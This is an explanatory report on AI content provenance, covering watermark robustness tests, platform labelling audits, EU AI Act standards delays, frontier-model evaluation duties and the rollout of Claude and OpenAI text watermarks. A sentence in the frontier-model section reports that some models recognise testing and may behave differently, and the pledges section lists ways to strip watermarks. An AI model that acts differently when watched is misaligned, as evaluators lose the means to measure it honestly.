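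Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested how well tools can do this, but included only openly available ones, so Google's image watermark was left out. PixelSeal, the image watermark with the best overall score, kept 98.8% of its bits after ordinary JPEG compression, but all 256 bits were correct in only 32% of images. That is good enough to confirm an identifier the software already expects, but not to read an unknown one exactly. TrustMark, which has built-in error correction, recovered the exact identifier from every image at its default strength. But its detectors reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version, and they failed when an image was cropped to the middle quarter of its area.

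In a harsher test that included rotation, added captions and simulated re-photographing, either TrustMark or a fingerprint worked on 69% of the altered images. Using both does not always help, because adding a watermark changed one open fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their originals.

False matches are more dangerous here than in most searches because they give a picture the history of a different one. The benchmark's main results allow one false match in 10 million comparisons. At that rate, a registry of about 100,000 images would produce roughly one false match for every hundred unregistered images that people look up, and a registry of 10 million would produce about one for every unregistered image.

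C2PA has standardised the signed record, called a manifest, but not the watermark used to recover it if it is lost. In September 2026, C2PA's list of recovery methods contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints. A platform that wanted to recover every lost manifest might have to run dozens of detectors.

### Pledges and products

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists watermarks for AI-generated "audio or visual content" among them. The companies also promised to work with each other and with standards bodies "as appropriate" on a technical framework for identifying such content (quoted in ANSI 2023). Eight more companies joined later. The pledge set no deadline or penalty,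 and its watermarking commitment did not cover text.

Google went beyond the pledge in 2024 by putting SynthID-Text into Gemini. It published the method and released code that other developers could use.

OpenAI had built a text watermark too but did not release it. In August 2024 it said the method was highly accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing. But people could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking the chatbot to insert a special character between words and then deleting that character. OpenAI also worried that detection would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one in a thousand human-written essays would produce 1,000 false accusations per million.

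These are real drawbacks, but Google's watermark shares most of them and Google released it anyway. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI feared people would use ChatGPT less. In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Willison (2024), a software developer. Teachers and readers would get much of the benefit of such a tool, while OpenAI might lose customers to a chatbot without a watermark.

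OpenAI was more willing to mark images. In early 2024 it began adding Content Credentials to images from DALL·E 3, and in May it joined C2PA's steering committee. Its customers had less reason to object because the credentials were easy to remove.

### What platforms did with the credentials

In 2024 TikTok and LinkedIn also said they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video, and Meta said it would use them for images. TikTok planned to attach credentials to content that people made on TikTok and then downloaded, as Fortune (2024) reported.

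In October 2025 The Washington Post generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried credentials and uploaded it to eight social platforms. All eight removed the credentials, including those whose owners helped to run C2PA. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, in a description viewers had to click to open, and it called the clip "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI. The test used only one video.

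Labelling needs a separate test, because a platform can read a credential, show a label and then discard the credential. That month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported the results of a test in which it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read provenance data but sometimes use it only internally.

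Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with just over 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

Some of the failures arose because companies used different formats, or used the same format in different ways. Meta, despite its seat on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own AI service. It used an older type of metadata from the IPTC, the press industry's standards body. According to the IPTC, Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's Content Credentials but not Google's. Meta's Oversight Board (2026), which reviews the company's moderation decisions, was concerned by reports that only some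 output from Meta's AI tools was being properly labelled.

### Did incentives hold back stronger marks?

Nemecek and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies had good reasons to announce watermarks but not to build strong ones that outsiders could check. An announcement earns goodwill even if nobody can test the product. A company that marks its output before its competitors do may lose users to them. Political changes add to the risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for work on watermarking, but President Trump rescinded it in 2025, so a company that had invested in expectation of a rule might have wasted its money.

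They also point out that a public detector can help people forge a mark or remove one, as with the music watermarks of 2000. A private detector avoids this but costs money to run securely and leaves outsiders dependent on the company. This is more a technical trade-off than an incentive problem, since a company that wanted outside scrutiny would face it too.

The argument about losing users has the best support of these, because of the reports about ChatGPT. The paper offers little direct evidence of companies' motives, and Google is a partial counterexample. Google published its text watermark in enough detail for others to test the method, which a company seeking only good publicity would not need to do. But it kept the keys private, so outsiders could not freely check whether Gemini had written a particular passage.

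The argument fits the platforms fairly well. They had a finished, royalty-free format, and most of them labelled more content within five months of the first audit, so the technology was probably not the main obstacle. Hany Farid, a fake-detection specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that labelling "is not the highest priority for platforms". The threat formula predicts this low priority where nobody penalises inaction.

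OpenAI's later decisions also suggest that legal duties mattered. In May 2026, less than three months before marking rules began to apply in the EU and California, the company added Google's SynthID watermark to its images and opened a public tool for checking them. That October it extended its provenance work to text in the EU, citing compliance with the AI Act.

Nemecek and colleagues want every company to submit its watermark to the same set of tests, such as compression, cropping and paraphrasing, with the results made public. Testers would see the detector's answers but not the key. Companies would have to agree only on how to test a watermark, which should be easier than all adopting one company's design. But such tests would not let one company's detector read another's marks.

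## 2023–2026: Standards for testing and auditing AI systems

The EU is attempting something like these common watermark tests on a much larger scale. Its AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to test and document them, but leaves most of the methods to harmonised standards. Some of these systems are used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit or assisting the police. Others are safety components of products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

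A company that sells a CV-sorting program, for example, must check its data for bias, keep logs, let a person oversee the program and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't specify how many suitable applicants the program may wrongly reject, or how far its error rates may differ between men and women. A harmonised standard could explain how to measure both.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose experts come from national standards bodies. Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the Act before citing it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Citation gives AI systems that follow the standard a presumption of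 conformity with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that it covers, as the Commission noted when it revised its request in 2025.

Companies may comply without harmonised standards, but Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), who interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, call them "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". Providers of certain biometric systems need them even more, because without a harmonised standard or an official substitute they must pay an independent body to assess the system instead of assessing it themselves.

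Under Article 41, the Commission may write an official substitute, called a common specification, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss its deadline or produce something inadequate, and if it does not expect a suitable harmonised standard within a reasonable period. Following a common specification gives a company the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard, and a company that departs from it must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. This fallback is weaker than the one for dressers in the United States because the Commission has no deadline for acting.

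### An optimistic timetable

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025, a little under two years. The EU did not adopt the Act until June 2024, so JTC 21 spent the first year writing standards for a law that was still changing. ISO and IEC allow three years for an international standard, and the IETF standards in Simcoe's study took a little over two years on average. JTC 21 would probably have missed its deadline even if all its members had been eager to finish.

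It could not simply adopt existing international standards either. The main one on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, largely addresses risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights.

Adam Leon Smith reported in a newsletter on AI standards that the target moved to August 2025 and then to 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what they called an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work. Normally, national bodies comment and vote on a draft in a stage called the enquiry, the committee revises it, and the national bodies then vote formally. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the most delayed drafts could skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. The committee would address any comments in the next version,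 after publication.

The law firm CMS reported that critics also objected to a smaller drafting group, and that some of the drafters expected the changes to do serious harm. The shortcut also risks saving no time. If an enquiry uncovers a real flaw and the committee publishes anyway, the Commission may decline to cite the standard, and the review would then use up the time the committee saved.

The following table compares when three drafts should have entered the enquiry stage with when they did. The dates come from iTeh Standards' online catalogue entries for *prEN 18286*, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

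| Subject | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 10 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | expected January 2027 |
| Logging | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | expected May 2027 |

The draft on risk management also went out for enquiry in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

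The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to support the Act. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In December it was apparently still the only harmonised standard for the Act. The committee has published 18 AI standards and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, but the published ones highlighted there include three background reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

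EN 18286 sets out how a company in any sector should organise its work (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Manufacturers have used quality management standards for decades, so JTC 21 had many examples to follow. It had far fewer for bias or robustness, where a standard has to specify how to measure these properties. A company can therefore already get a presumption of conformity for its procedures, but not yet for the accuracy of its CV-sorting program.

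### Did companies slow the work?

In July 2025, 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and several consumer groups, wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay to the Act. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) argues that it was "especially regrettable" for industry to cite missing standards to justify a pause, because industry was mainly responsible for their delay. The digital rights group epicenter.works made the same accusation and urged the Commission to take alternative measures so that industry could not set the agenda.

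The letter does not identify a standard that companies delayed or explain how they did it. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeats the charge, but it cites the letter, which BEUC had signed, so it adds no independent evidence.

ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in European standardisation, is a better source because it takes part in the work. It blames the technical complexity of the subject, a lack of understanding of how to draft the standards, "obfuscation" about how to draft them, and inefficient management. The word "obfuscation" suggests that someone was making the task harder on purpose, but ANEC does not name anyone. Outsiders can't easily check, since the committee's drafts and discussions are mostly confidential. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent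 and inclusive the process is.

The timing also makes deliberate delay less likely as the main cause, at least at first. The Act's duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, whether or not standards existed. A company that held up a standard would only have made its own compliance harder, unless it expected the EU to postpone the duties. Ministers and officials were openly discussing a postponement by June 2025, after the committee had missed its first deadline. From then on, each delay strengthened the case for postponement.

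Companies also wanted different things. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* argues that without the standards, small firms have no clear way to demonstrate compliance, while large technology companies can use their legal budgets and compliance teams to manage the uncertainty. Small firms therefore had more reason to want the standards finished, but they were less able to spare engineers to help write them.

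### The proposal to wait for standards

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until companies had the tools to comply with them. The duties would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission issued a decision confirming that the tools were available, and to Annex I systems twelve months after it. Without a decision, they would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

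This trigger clause had an end date, which made it much less open to abuse than New Jersey's handgun law. If the Commission had issued its decision on 1 February 2027, the Annex III duties would have started on 1 August, four months before the end date. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to those systems, so nobody could have gained from delaying a standard beyond that point. The Commission could also have relied on common specifications or its own guidelines, so a slow committee could not have blocked the decision by itself.

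Even so, the Commission estimated that delaying companies' duties would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Niestadt also reports that SME United, which represents small businesses, considered it necessary to link the timetable to standards. Two telecommunications associations cited in the briefing wanted the duties not to start until a full year after the standards were in place. In *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, had asked for 24 more months.

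CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. It asked for the two end dates in the Commission's plan. Under that plan the duties could have started earlier but never later, so by fixing the dates its members gave up none of the delay they could have gained from slow standards.

### Why legislators fixed the dates

EU governments backed fixed dates in the Council on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees did the same five days later, by 101 votes to 9. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives the reason as "predictability and legal certainty". Under the Commission's plan, a company would have learned its deadline only six or twelve months ahead. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that this uncertainty concerned both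 Parliament and the Council. VinciWorks' *The Digital Omnibus isn’t a way to just buy time* reports that Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had also rejected "floating" dates in a draft opinion.

The argument that a link to standards would reward delay came mainly from consumer groups. In September 2025, before the proposal appeared, ANEC warned that a postponement would show that "regulatory ambitions can be stalled by technical and standardisation processes". It pointed out that harmonised standards are voluntary and that companies are used to working under rules while standards develop. BEUC opposed the extension but asked that any postponement be unconditional, strictly limited and non-renewable, to avoid encouraging further delays. Legislators officially justified the fixed dates as providing certainty, but the dates also met part of BEUC's demand.

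The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have started. According to the law firm Cooley, the Annex III duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2028, 12 months later. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the postponement to the late arrival of standards, common specifications and other guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission had therefore not yet adopted common specifications, its fallback when standards are missing.

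The postponement may matter for longer than 16 months, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. According to the recitals, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a particular type and model by then can keep selling others without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Frequent updates will bring many AI systems under the rules, but a company might delay an improvement to keep the exemption.

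The New Approach of 1985 was meant to avoid such delays by letting a law apply before its standards were ready. For AI, legislators decided that companies could not reasonably comply without the standards. In practice, the missing standards had the same effect as an unmet trigger clause, although the Act had no such clause.

The new dates give companies a reason to finish the standards only if companies believe the dates will hold. In that case, the lack of a standard once again makes compliance harder. If they expect another postponement, as drug companies came to do with their tracing deadline, a missing standard is a reason to wait. The logging standard may test this. It is expected to be published on 30 May 2027, and the Commission took about three months to give EN 18286 legal effect after its adoption. At the same pace, companies could rely on the logging standard from about September,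 three months before the duties begin. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had asked for at least six months.

The committee will also have more to do. The regulation tells the Commission to request standards that let a company show compliance with both the AI Act and a product law at once, according to the text published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A maker of medical devices would need only one set of tests and documents, but the new standards are to build on AI standards the committee has not finished.

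### Frontier models: duties without an agreed test

The AI Act sets different rules for the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. Since August 2025 it has required developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No harmonised standard contains such protocols. Developers can rely instead on the general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

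Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to test for dangers including help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and loss of human control. The code's detailed guidance on good practice includes making tests reproducible and trying hard to bring out what a model can do. Signatories must generally bring in independent evaluators too, unless they search for qualified ones and find none. The code doesn't prescribe a particular test or a pass mark.

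The 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to approve the code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity. According to the recitals, this was because codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard would give that presumption, so developers have something to gain from agreeing on methods.

American state laws give developers even more freedom to choose their tests. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027,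 also relies on published frameworks. A developer can satisfy such laws with tests it designed itself, provided it describes them honestly and follows its own framework.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Even without an agreed test, an auditor can check whether a developer kept its promises by comparing the developer's records with its framework. Judging whether those promises were adequate is much harder, because the auditor needs an outside measure of adequate testing.

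Several organisations are working on parts of such a measure. ISO and IEC have published a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, and another for the bodies that audit companies against it. Like EN 18286, these deal with procedures and don't show how to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute offers free software called Inspect that lets different teams run the same test in the same way. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, in which software scores a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks. This work makes individual tests more reliable, but it does not settle which tests a developer must run or what result should stop a release.

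### Is the science too young?

Many researchers think it is too early to standardise the tests themselves. One reason is that the result depends heavily on how the tester runs them. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. If the tester allows one attempt, the model will probably fail. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

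1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Both results are correct, and a developer could honestly report either. Better instructions or extra software tools can also raise the score. A failed test doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, since another tester might have found a way to bring it out. Some models also recognise when someone is testing them and may then behave differently.

A detailed standard could also be out of date by the time it appeared. Models have gone from failing a benchmark to nearly solving it in about a year, while an international standard can take three years. If a law named the benchmark, developers would have a reason to train for it, and a good score would mean less. The old argument that technology changes too quickly for mandates is stronger here because the mandate itself can make the test less useful.

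Developers, on the other hand, benefit while methods remain unsettled, because they can choose which tests to run, how many attempts to allow and what result counts as dangerous. This makes it hard for outsiders to compare two companies or prove that one tested carelessly. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, an auditor may gain business by accepting weak tests, much as a phone company can earn money by vouching for a robocaller.

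However, developers have less to gain from the lack of a standard than online services did under the 1998 copyright law. Those services had no duty until a standard existed, whereas a frontier developer must publish its framework or carry out its evaluations regardless. Without a standard, the duty is vaguer and easier to meet, but a regulator or court could later decide that the developer's tests were inadequate. A careful developer might well prefer an agreed method that protected it from this risk and made less careful competitors spend as much on testing.

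The scientific objection is convincing for pass marks and fixed lists of test questions, but much weaker for record-keeping. Developers could agree to report the exact model version, the tools it had, the number of attempts and how long the testers worked, even if they disagree about which dangers matter most. In the example above, the number of attempts would explain why one tester reported a failure and the other a success. Such an agreement would need little new science, so if developers resisted it, incentives would be a better explanation than immature technology.

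## 2025–2026: The European rule on marking AI content takes effect

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by at least a year because the standards were late. But Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the rule on marking AI-generated content, applied to newly launched systems on 2 August 2026 as planned, although companies had no agreed way to read each other's watermarks. Regulation 2026/1744 gave providers of systems already on the EU market four more months, until 2 December. Ball (2026) pointed out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer fell into this older group.

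### What Article 50(2) requires

The duty falls on each provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text. A provider can comply without its competitors' agreement, and must do so even if they refuse. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* explains that the duty extends well beyond the large AI developers, because a firm that builds a product on another company's model can also count as a provider.

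Providers must mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A hidden mark that nobody could check for would meet only the first requirement. Neither requires a visible label, which a separate rule covers for people who publish deepfakes and certain texts. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Act exempts ordinary help with editing, such as proofreading.

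The marks and detectors must also be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which technical standards may reflect.

Because of these qualifications, standards indirectly affect what the duty requires. If no company can read another's watermark, each can argue that interoperable watermarks are not yet the state of the art. Companies therefore still have some reason to delay agreeing on a standard. That reason is much weaker than it was for online services under the 1998 copyright law, because AI companies must mark their output anyway and a regulator may take a stricter view of what is feasible.

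The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Rule That Forces AI Outputs into the Open*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rule, so the actual risk of a fine depends on how strictly each one interprets "technically feasible".

### A code in place of a standard

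In September 2025 the European Commission's AI Office started work on a code of practice to explain what providers should do. Six independent experts led the drafting and consulted more than 187 participants in three rounds, according to the Commission. They published the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duty began. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judged it adequate.

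The work took about nine months, a quarter of the time that ISO and IEC allow for an international standard. It was probably faster partly because companies could comment on the text but did not have to approve it. The experts also left several of the hardest technical questions for later.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a signature is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it protects companies less than a harmonised standard would. But the Commission has promised to focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, which makes the risk easier to predict. Other providers have to satisfy the authorities in their own way, though they may have more freedom in how they mark content. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's guidelines let a provider rely on a single marking technique if that technique meets all four quality requirements, whereas the code normally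 requires two.

Those two layers are signed metadata and a watermark. They apply to images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short passages are exempt, but signatories must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), even though the watermark may be less reliable than in a long document.

Signatories must also try to preserve metadata on files that users feed into their systems, and their terms of use must forbid people from deliberately removing it. But the code only encourages signatories that run social media platforms to preserve metadata on those platforms. This leaves a large gap, since all eight platforms in The Washington Post's 2025 test removed the credentials from an AI-generated video.

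### Free detectors, with an exception for text

Signatories must offer a free detector, because a mark is useful only to people who can check for it. They must open the detector to the general public if the public may see the content. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use of a detector that is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, researchers, schools and some others always get free access. The detector must delete whatever people submit once it has finished checking.

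The main exception covers detectors for watermarks in plain text. Because these detectors can give misleading results, a signatory may restrict them to verified experts with a legitimate need. The restriction is supposed to end when more reliable detectors become the state of the art, but the code gives no date. It works like a trigger clause, and the companies that build the detectors have a good deal of influence over when the public can use them.

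The testing rules give companies similar discretion. Signatories must measure how often their detectors make mistakes with content of different lengths and subjects. They must also check whether marks survive compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks. The code sets no maximum error rate. Until the AI Office endorses common tests, each company can use its own, and it may choose whether to involve outside experts. Two companies could therefore both report good results that nobody can compare. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday raised this problem in 2025 when they called for common tests.

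### Which detector to ask

*AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) points out that if 100 companies offer the same open AI model and each watermarks its output with its own secret key, someone who finds a suspicious post would have to try 100 detectors.

Trying them all would also produce false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a passage written by a person is

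1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

To bring this back down to 1%, each detector would have to flag only about one unmarked passage in 10,000. That stricter threshold would make it miss more marked text.

Measure 3.4 of the code deals with this problem. The drafters acknowledged that interoperability standards were "yet to be developed, except for digitally signed metadata". Signatories therefore had to use an established standard for metadata from the start, and publish instructions for reaching their other detectors. By 2 February 2027, they must also adopt at least one of four solutions for watermarks:

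- a common access method, so that software can send a query to the right company's detector and understand the answer;
- a signpost in the content itself, which anyone can read and which identifies the detector to use;
- a shared detector, run by a group of signatories that any other signatory can join;
- another solution that works about as well.

None of these requires companies to use the same watermark. The common access method resembles the converters that Farrell and Simcoe describe. Agreeing on this method is a much smaller task than choosing a single watermark, and it leaves companies less to disagree about.

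A company can also add a signpost without waiting for others, so a single competitor cannot hold up the whole scheme the way online services could under the copyright law. But people who can read a public signpost can also learn to remove it, or copy it onto content that a person made. The code calls for safeguards against misuse without specifying them.

The larger risk is that companies choose incompatible solutions. One might add signposts while another joins a shared detector, and a newspaper would then need software that handles both. The drafters tried to prevent this by requiring the access method to support signposts and the shared detector to work with others, but they did not name anyone to choose between rival designs if companies disagree. Signatories promise only to cooperate "in good faith" on better solutions and to adopt standards in good time as they emerge, where technically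 feasible.

The Commission planned to launch two task forces of signatories in September 2026 to share good practice and help implement the code. Nemecek and colleagues, writing after the duty began in August, found that providers had no shared interface for detection.

### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small and recent companies. On 18 November the European Commission listed 266, but only 103 had signed the section for providers, which contains the promise to mark content. The other section covers organisations that publish AI-generated content, and its signatories included Bulgari and Lufthansa.

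The providers' list included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Adobe, ElevenLabs or Midjourney. Companies that stay outside the code must still mark their output and make the marks interoperable as far as feasible, but they have not promised to do anything by February 2027. A detector that covered every signatory but no other company would therefore miss some popular generators.

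Many companies were not ready in August. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers of AI images, video and audio, including some that had not signed. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognised every test image from that company's generator.

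Timing partly explains this, because the EU gave older systems until December. But California's law already required large providers to offer a public detector, and companies had known about both laws for a long time. The lack of an interoperability standard also doesn't explain why a detector failed to recognise its own company's images.

### Anthropic marks text worldwide

Anthropic went further than the EU required. In August 2026 it announced that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generated, in every country, and that users could not turn the watermark off. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". The watermark uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text.

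Thousands of people reacted angrily online to the announcement. Some complained that the watermark would damage Claude's writing and especially its computer code. Others suspected that it secretly identified users. People also called it useless because anyone could remove it, or sinister because nobody could. Nemecek and colleagues point out that these complaints cannot both be right. A tool that claimed to remove the watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

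Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) noted that Google had used the same approach in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, so some of the anger may have come from people learning about it for the first time.

The reaction is some evidence that a company can lose customers by marking its output before its competitors do. TechRadar's *'New models will mark AI-generated content from day one'* quoted a prediction that Claude would "start hemorrhaging customers", and business newspapers reported that people were cancelling subscriptions. These reports do not show how many people left or whether they came back. An EU-wide duty should reduce this risk, because customers in Europe cannot easily avoid watermarks by switching to another large provider.

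A more practical worry was that Claude would mark work that people had written themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gave the example of a press office that drafts a statement and uses Claude only to tidy or translate it. The danger is probably small for light proofreading, because if Claude changes 20 words in a 400-word statement, only those 20 can carry much of a signal. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the mark may be just as strong as in text that Claude wrote from scratch, and the watermark can't be used to tell the two apart.

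By December Anthropic had extended the watermark to many older models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models in all, but warns that six of the older ones may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings for how randomly the models choose words. Anthropic also attaches Content Credentials to supported files.

### OpenAI starts with Europe

OpenAI announced its plan on 5 October, two months after Anthropic. Over the following weeks, it would start watermarking eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for users in the EU. Businesses and developers who connect their own software to certain OpenAI models could turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it would be off by default. The company said a regional start would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", as quoted in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after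 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid the kind of reaction Anthropic had met. Someone outside Europe who dislikes watermarks can still use ChatGPT without one. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations".

OpenAI's own test results support this. It set the detector for its method, textGrain, to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

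Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a chatbot that watermarks its text. If the detector finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 900, it will flag 80 essays correctly and nine by mistake. If students edit their essays enough to reduce detection to 17%, it will flag only 17 correctly and still flag nine by mistake, so about a third of the flags would be wrong.

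### Does a watermark make the text worse?

Nemecek and colleagues tested the complaints about quality using the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. Two answers used the same random seed, one with the watermark and one without. The third had no watermark and used a different seed, which showed how much two unwatermarked answers differ by chance. The researchers decided before the test how large a difference they would treat as negligible.

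The watermark made no measurable difference to prose. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, fell by 0.3% on both models, well within the 5% limit. Changing only the seed moved it by 1.5% on Llama. An AI judge compared the answers in pairs without being told which had the watermark. Most pairs were ties, and the watermarked answers won about as often as the others, with overall scores of 50.1% and 51.5%. People might notice differences that an AI judge misses, but the result agrees with Google's earlier comparison of 20 million responses.

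The results for code were less clear. The models attempted 364 programming problems ten times each. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unwatermarked ones. On Llama, the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%. That 3.1-point loss is hard to explain by chance, and its margin of error extended slightly past the five-point limit the researchers had set. They conclude that fears about quality were largely disproportionate. That seems fair for prose, but a programmer could reasonably care about three points. Results from two small open models also don't show whether Claude's code suffers in the same way.

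Code created a bigger problem for detection. One test of a detector is how often it scores a marked sample higher than an unmarked one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. This detector was right 78% and 82% of the time for prose on the two models, but only 55% and 57% for code. Most of the programs were also too short to give the detector much evidence. A company could therefore watermark code exactly as it watermarks prose and still do little to make the code detectable, though the Act covers both.

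At the same 1% false-alarm rate as in OpenAI's tests, the detector found 39% of marked 200-token prose passages on both models, and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. OpenAI's figures of 80% and 95% are much higher, but the two sets of results come from different models, subjects and detectors. A common test would show how much of the gap comes from OpenAI's method. OpenAI also reports that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but it published no numbers for that comparison.

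### What outsiders can check

Nemecek and colleagues' argument goes beyond their measurements, because they tested a published method on an open model rather than the product that a company sells. Anthropic could be running SynthID-Text at a different strength, or switching it off wherever the next word is nearly certain. Its explanation suggests that it does something like this for exact answers and much computer code, but it has not published a threshold or the share of output affected. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of Claude's text carries a useful mark.

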